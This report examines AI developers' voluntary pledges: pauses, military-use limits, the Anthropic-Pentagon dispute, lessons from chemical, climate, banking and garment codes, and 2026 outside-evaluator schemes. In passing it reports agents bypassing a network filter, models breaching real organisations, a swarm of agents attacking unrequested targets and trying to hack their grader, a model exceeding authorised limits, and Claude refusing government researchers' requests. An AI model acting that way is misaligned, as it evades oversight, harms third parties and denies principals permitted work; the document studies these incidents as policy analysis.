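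OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their operation with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It set no date, and only OpenAI can judge whether it is confident, so outsiders can't tell when the pause should end.

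Days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has thresholds for abilities such as hacking, but none for how reliably a model keeps within its instructions. OpenAI therefore appears to have shelved the model because of the test results, without its framework requiring it to.

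Anthropic's halt also followed security failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic still promised to delay a model in two situations, but neither covers such an incident, and it had removed cyber operations from its policy five months before the disclosure. It acted under the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. Version 3.4 didn't require the six-week delay of pre-training that Anthropic announced in November either.

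These halts match Karnofsky's prediction as he worded it, since no company clearly stopped because its policy required it. They also weaken his case against committing to a pause in advance. He worried about the long period in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, which is a serious problem for tests of biological knowledge. A break-in by an agent into another company's computers is much harder to dispute. A developer could promise that after any such break-in it will stop the run involved for a fixed number of days and publish the cause before resuming. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can halt for a few weeks, and the victim of the break-in could often tell whether the promise applied.

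## Promises about military use, and what happened when governments became customers

A promise about military use restricts what a developer's customers do with its models as well as what the developer does, whereas a pause pledge restricts only the developer. One of those customers may be a government with a large budget and the power to punish a supplier. Google made the best-known promise of this kind in 2018. By February 2025, Google, OpenAI and Meta had all withdrawn or narrowed their promises.

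### Google's exclusion of weapons

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. The work became public in March 2018, and by early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

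On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technology made mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. This was less than the staff had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

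Given the timing, the letter most likely caused both decisions. Keeping the promise cost Google little at first, since its part of Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million, though some managers expected that to grow. A better test came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles. The letter therefore changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

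Google deleted its list of excluded applications on 4 February 2025, after keeping it for six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security, among other aims. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no application that it will refuse. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies, including Google, in classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for members of Congress by Harris and Cho.

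### How OpenAI and Meta changed their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words in a rewrite that it said made the policy clearer, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It argued that some national security work fits its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording would have barred an army clerk from using the models to summarise a memo, so there was a good case for narrowing it. But OpenAI did not announce that it was opening its models to the military, and most people learned of the change from the news site The Intercept.

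Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model. Meta publishes the models' weights for anyone to download, so the ban mainly restrained people who were willing to follow it. It had therefore never protected much, which gave Meta a fair reason to make the exception.

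### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

A month after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute released the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. About 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by its launch. They promised to have no part in making, trading or using weapons that select and attack people without human control. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Elon Musk signed as individuals.

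DeepMind's signature did not bind the rest of Google, and Hassabis later helped explain why Google had dropped its wider exclusion. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, is another of the eight companies that supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Musk also co-leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future military technology, with Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*.

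Hassabis and Musk may both have kept their word, since a company can sell an army software for planning or paperwork and still refuse to help build autonomous weapons. But the pledge included no way to check compliance, and outsiders can't inspect classified work. It was also unclear whether a company Musk started five years after signing had to honour the pledge.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

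American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

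In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that "lawful" was too weak a limit because existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible.

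The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

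Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Few AI promises have been tested so clearly, because Anthropic knew the penalty before it refused. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the old pause pledge, took effect on the day of the meeting with Hegseth, so Anthropic gave up one promise in the same week that it kept another. This was probably because refusing two uses could lose it a very large customer but would still let it build models for everyone else, whereas a long pause would have weakened it with all its customers at once. Anthropic also could not have hidden giving way to Hegseth, because the whole dispute was about whether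 it would sign.

### What the refusal cost, and where the dispute stands

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was reporting in February 2026. The greater danger was that other customers would leave. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

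Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. As the plaintiff, it had a reason to estimate high, and Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before most of the harm could occur. The refusal also won Anthropic customers. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May. It is unknown how much of that growth came from the dispute.

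Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 supply chain security law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one |
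| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Result | Hegseth can't enforce this designation or his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them |

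Evidence that Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helped persuade the appeals court, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges reasoned that if a model might refuse during a military operation, the Pentagon could fairly treat it as a risk, whatever its maker intended. Lin had found the same kind of evidence weak. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. She also found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

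Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because, in three major cases since 2018, the court has overturned panels that sided with the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

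Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors that use Claude in federal work face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins.

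Other parts of the government remain customers. Anthropic now offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic has lost most of its Pentagon work and kept both restrictions.

### Objections to Anthropic's position

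People who oppose military AI altogether can say that Anthropic refused very little. Its ban on surveillance protects only Americans, and its objection to autonomous weapons concerns the reliability of today's models, so it could lapse as the models improve. The US military used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Amodei stressed in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic's terms permit work on foreign intelligence, so they would probably have allowed the drone analysis that Google's staff protested in 2018. Anyone who takes the Google letter as the standard will conclude that even the most resistant company has given up most of what those employees wanted.

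The Pentagon complains that Anthropic refused too much. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the California court's findings. Michael's more serious argument is about control. He testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a meeting that the Pentagon could call them for permission when it needed an exception. If that is accurate, officers might have had to call a company during an emergency, which few armed forces would accept. But the offer concerned exceptions to the two bans, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve operations more generally.

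### Why most of these promises gave way

Google employees could make demands of the company in 2018 because their skills were scarce and rival companies were eager to hire them. Their position was weaker by April 2024, when Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said the workers had disrupted its offices, and it kept the contract. Employees still take sides, but with less effect on their own companies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic in March 2026. They filed in a personal capacity, and both employers kept supplying the Pentagon.

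Staff pressure explains less at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's ban on military use was a line in its usage policy, Meta's was a line in its licence, and neither followed a staff revolt like Google's. The bans were probably easier to delete because nobody inside the companies had fought for them.

Politics also changed. Google dropped its exclusion two weeks after Trump returned to office, but his return can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Meta had loosened their rules while Joe Biden was president. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China had made defence work more respectable in the technology industry. Trump's return had more effect on the terms of that work. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so a company that wanted the business had to argue for any limit of its own.

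The money in these contracts is too small to explain much by itself. The government's leverage over Anthropic came from its power over other companies, since a supplier that loses the Pentagon as a customer may also lose the Pentagon's contractors. Rivals added to the pressure, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He could not have said this if the four companies that won contracts of up to $200 million in July 2025 had all insisted on the same two limits beforehand.

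OpenAI now says it has similar limits. In principles published in July 2026, it states that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These bans seem to conflict with Hegseth's order, so either the Pentagon made an exception for OpenAI or the bans cover only what the Pentagon already considers unlawful. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he may not have been impartial, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

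Even a firm limit depends on the customer's good faith. Anthropic's usage policy binds military customers only by contract, and the company can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it may never know whether the Pentagon has kept to the policy.

### The case for arming democracies

The companies mainly argue that authoritarian states will use AI in war anyway, so if the most careful companies refuse all military work, democracies will have to defend themselves with worse tools or buy from less careful suppliers. Some of the work is also plainly defensive. Participants in Anthropic's pilot programme for its Mythos models reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, although Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious or how many the participants fixed.

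A second argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

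These are good reasons to give up a ban on all military work, as OpenAI did in 2024, but they don't explain why Google deleted its whole list. The 2018 principles already allowed Google to help with cyber defence. One of the exclusions it removed covered surveillance that breaks international norms, and democracies don't need that kind of surveillance to defend themselves. Google could have kept that exclusion and rewritten the one on weapons.

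The argument about elected governments has more force against Anthropic, but it applies only where legislators have made a decision. Amodei argued that they had not done so on surveillance, because Congress wrote the existing laws before AI could carry it out. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. If Congress banned the two uses that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could keep its "any lawful use" clause and no supplier would have to refuse them alone.

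## What voluntary pledges in other industries show about monitoring and penalties

There are too few frontier AI developers, and their promises are too recent, to measure statistically what those promises changed. Chemical makers, large polluters, banks and clothing brands have made similar promises in much greater numbers. Researchers can compare their records by who checked the promises and what happened to companies that broke them.

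### A code without penalties

The trade association of US chemical makers adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. All members had to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the code when King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

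American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

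Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began. They did not clean up faster afterwards, and in some models they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but this test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that membership brought no visible improvement.

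After 1990, non-members began cutting their emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. A member could easily have missed this difference, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and many members could truthfully say that they polluted less than before they signed. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, it protected its members from pressure that would otherwise have made them improve.

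Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox did not measure accidents, because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm, so the code may have made plants safer in ways that emissions figures don't show.

### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox compared the chemical code with a more successful one in the nuclear power industry. American nuclear operators have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox therefore proposed that self-regulation needs penalties and "informed outsiders" to impose them.

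The chemical industry adopted part of this advice. By October 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required every member to get third-party certification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

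Later research found little evidence that third-party certification made voluntary programs more effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares members with other plants before and after certification became compulsory, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically detectable average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on the risk or severity of accidents.

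These results don't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one at some plants. But they come close to isolating the effect of compulsory outside checks, because the programme already existed when the checks were added. A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked the wrong thing. If a code requires a company to have a system for managing pollution, an honest inspector can certify the system while the pollution stays the same. The nuclear inspectors also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

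### Climate targets that disappeared

Climate targets avoid one weakness of Responsible Care, since they usually specify both a quantity and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. Together they directly produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions. The targets and results came from CDP, which surveys companies about their effect on the climate. The study counted a target as dropped if a firm had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final survey.

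| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms that issued a press release about it | Firms whose result the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Some firms dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But judging by the emissions they disclosed, 63% of firms that dropped a target for cutting total emissions would have missed it. If that rate held for all 320 firms that dropped targets, about 200 would have missed theirs, and the true failure rate would be about 28% instead of 8.5%.

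Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had already admitted them. For the 88 firms as a group, the researchers found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings. But around the time of the articles, FedEx and Kraft Heinz lost 4% and 6% of their market value, relative to what was expected. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors may penalize firms that admit missing their targets.

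Announcing the targets significantly improved firms' environmental ratings and long-term media sentiment toward them. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise and lose nothing by missing it, provided it kept quiet about the failure.

In countries that required companies to publish environmental information, firms dropped 34% of the targets, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it publicly. Another possible explanation is that firms elsewhere exaggerated their successes, since the results are self-reported. If the first explanation is right, a monitor who records only whether companies met their current promises will push some of them to withdraw the difficult ones. The monitor would also have to record every withdrawal and ask for the result at the original deadline.

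Companies revise targets even more often than they drop them. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) collected the targets that 2,986 American companies published between 2000 and 2024. Of the firms with an emissions target, 83% changed one before it was due. About 42% of the revisions weakened the target and 15% strengthened it. The electricity company Xcel Energy missed targets for 2012 and 2017, then promised in 2018 to cut its emissions by 80% by 2030.

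### Firms that promise differ from firms that don't

Companies choose whether to make a pledge, and their reasons for choosing may also affect what they do afterward. Statisticians call this selection, and it can make a pledge look more or less effective than it is.

The bias can run in either direction. Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, so a simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the code look harmful. Dirtier firms also tended to improve faster, perhaps because they hadn't yet made the cheap repairs, so a simple comparison of progress could have made the code look better than it was. By contrast, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found in *Corporate Net Zero Targets* that companies with better climate management were more likely to make a long-term pledge to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add to it.

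To reduce this bias, Dietz and Hastreiter compared changes in companies that had promised net zero with changes in similar companies that had not yet done so, matching them by size, emissions, management quality, region and industry. In the matched sample of 960 firms, they found no statistically significant cut in emissions in the years after the promise. Most estimates were of lower emissions, but they were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut from none. Companies that promised net zero did adopt more of the demanding management practices, such as long-range planning, but they began doing so the year before the announcement. They may have been preparing for the promise, or the promise may only have announced a change they had already decided on.

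Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a chief executive's convictions. Laws can also hide the effect of a pledge. Aldy and colleagues imagine two identical firms, one with only a carbon tax and the other with only a pledge. If both cut emissions equally, a researcher who overlooks the tax will conclude that the pledge achieved nothing.

Companies also choose where to disclose their promises, which adds a second selection effect. In 2023, CDP's data included no target for 58% of the American firms that had one recorded by either CDP or Aldy and colleagues. Research that relies on CDP therefore describes only the firms that chose to answer its survey. The gap was much smaller in the early 2010s, so it affects the study of the 2020 targets less than it would a similar study today.

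### How the banks left together

Each departure from a joint pledge also makes it easier for the next member to leave. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 under a United Nations finance programme, asked banks to align their loans and investments with net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers claimed membership broke antitrust law, and that banks feared lawsuits.

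The alliance loosened its rules in 2025, but departures spread from the United States to Canada and beyond. In August its leaders proposed ending membership and only publishing guidance. The remaining members voted to shut it down, and it closed on 3 October, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). A sister group for asset managers had suspended its work in January, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest, left. In October the group stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

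The banks left because they faced a penalty only if they stayed, not because a rival had cheated, which is how promises fail in the repeated game between two firms. AI companies that agree to slow down together could also be accused of collusion, so they would be wise to settle with governments whether the agreement is legal before they sign it.

The banks' individual climate pledges lasted longer than their joint one. Wells Fargo dropped its climate targets, but the other five major American banks still had theirs in early 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore's three largest banks also kept their climate plans after the alliance closed. Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, considers the American targets too weak and notes that the banks still finance new oil and gas projects.

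### A promise that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Signing was voluntary, but brands that signed accepted binding arbitration, and the unions could ask a court in a brand's home country to enforce the award. More than 200 brands eventually joined. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, declined to sign and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that July. Several had objected to the Accord's legal liability.

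| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | More than 200, mostly European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | Several hundred |
| Unions' role | Signed it and held half the seats on its governing committee | Neither signed nor shared control |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Repairs finished by late 2018, by its own count | About 90% | 93% |

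Both groups sent engineers into the factories, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. The Accord's first inspections found more than 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits, missing fire doors and overloaded columns. If a factory refused to make repairs, the brands in the group had to stop buying from it, which could force a factory that sold mainly to those brands to close.

The unions used the arbitration clause twice, both times in 2016, against brands they accused of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to ensure that suppliers could afford them. Both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. A member of Responsible Care would be unlikely to have to make such a payment.

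The comparison doesn't show that arbitration made the factories safer, because the Alliance reported a similar share of repairs without it. The two groups are also hard to compare, because brands chose which one to join, each group counted its own repairs, and many factories supplied members of both, so each group's inspections probably improved the other's figures. The repairs are better evidence for the effect of inspecting physical hazards and threatening to withdraw orders, which both groups did. Arbitration mattered more for holding the brands to their own commitments, such as helping to pay for the repairs.

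It may also have helped the arrangement to last. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. The Accord's signers renewed it that year, and a successor agreement that unions can also enforce followed in 2021. But the Accord could not force Bangladesh to keep its inspectors. In 2020, after pressure from factory owners and the courts, it handed its work there to a council that owners, brands and unions control jointly.

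### How far this applies to AI

There are fewer frontier AI companies than members of any of these programmes, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. The small number of operators is one reason the nuclear industry's scheme is thought to have worked. But nuclear operators also faced limited competition because of regulation, and had a regulator that could shut them down, neither of which is true of AI companies. With so few companies, one departure also does more damage than one bank leaving a group of 150, and researchers will never have a large enough sample to repeat King and Lenox's study.

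AI also changes much faster. A fire door that an engineer approves today will usually still work next year, and King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for a decade. But a safety test of an AI model may be out of date once the company retrains the model or gives it new tools. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would therefore have to repeat their work with each important change. Yearly certification, as in the chemical industry, would miss most of these changes.

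The hardest difference is in measuring harm. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model the way a factory weighs its waste, and the worst accidents that people fear have not happened, so they provide no data. The garment inspectors had a similar problem because few factories collapse, so they checked precautions that engineers already knew would prevent deaths, such as unlocked exits. AI has some precautions of this kind, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights, and outsiders could inspect those now. But no one yet knows which precautions would stop a model from deceiving its developers or acting against their instructions. An inspector can confirm that the company followed its procedure, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that this may change very little.

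Penalties may be easier to transfer to AI than measurements. The clothing brands had power over factories as their customers, and they used it together. Banks, hospitals and government departments that buy AI could similarly agree to stop buying from a developer that refuses an inspection or ignores its findings. They would need several acceptable suppliers to make the threat believable, and a willingness to go without the best model for a while.

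## Letting outsiders in: the evaluator and auditor pledges of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed letting outsiders into AI companies, much as clothing brands got inspectors into factories in Bangladesh so that they could check fire doors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense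 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believed an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access".
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
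3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. Amodei wants these evaluators to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. They could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to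 pace AI development*. He expected companies to agree on standards more easily once someone could verify them.

Sam Altman said the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. As reported there, his promise had no start date, but it did set a standard for access, since anyone who knows what OpenAI's staff can see can ask whether the evaluators see the same.

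Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described how he thinks good practices spread between companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Competition for staff may have influenced Altman's reply. But OpenAI's agents had carried out the July attack, so the company already had a strong reason to show that it would accept outside scrutiny.

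### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The accord describes four layers of control:

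1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. It covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
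4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is a promise, though one that is hard to enforce. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signers as writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" regardless of whether anyone requires it. Some summaries make the accord sound like advice, which nobody can break. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, for instance, presents the layers as things that companies "should" do.

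The accord contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As National Law Review explains, the accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods auditors must use, or whether their reports must be published. The board committee has no instructions for what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards but didn't choose a common auditor or testing method.

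The outside auditor's role is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company could therefore pass with weak controls that work as designed. The certifiers of American chemical plants had much the same problem.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began to deliver on its pledge on 15 October, about five weeks after Amodei made it. The talks beforehand had been difficult. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become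 more open, according to the Reuters account in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

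METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking permission. Anthropic can't veto a finding, but it can require METR to remove details in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed details.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | Can they publish without approval? | Evaluator |
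|---|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow question | No | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
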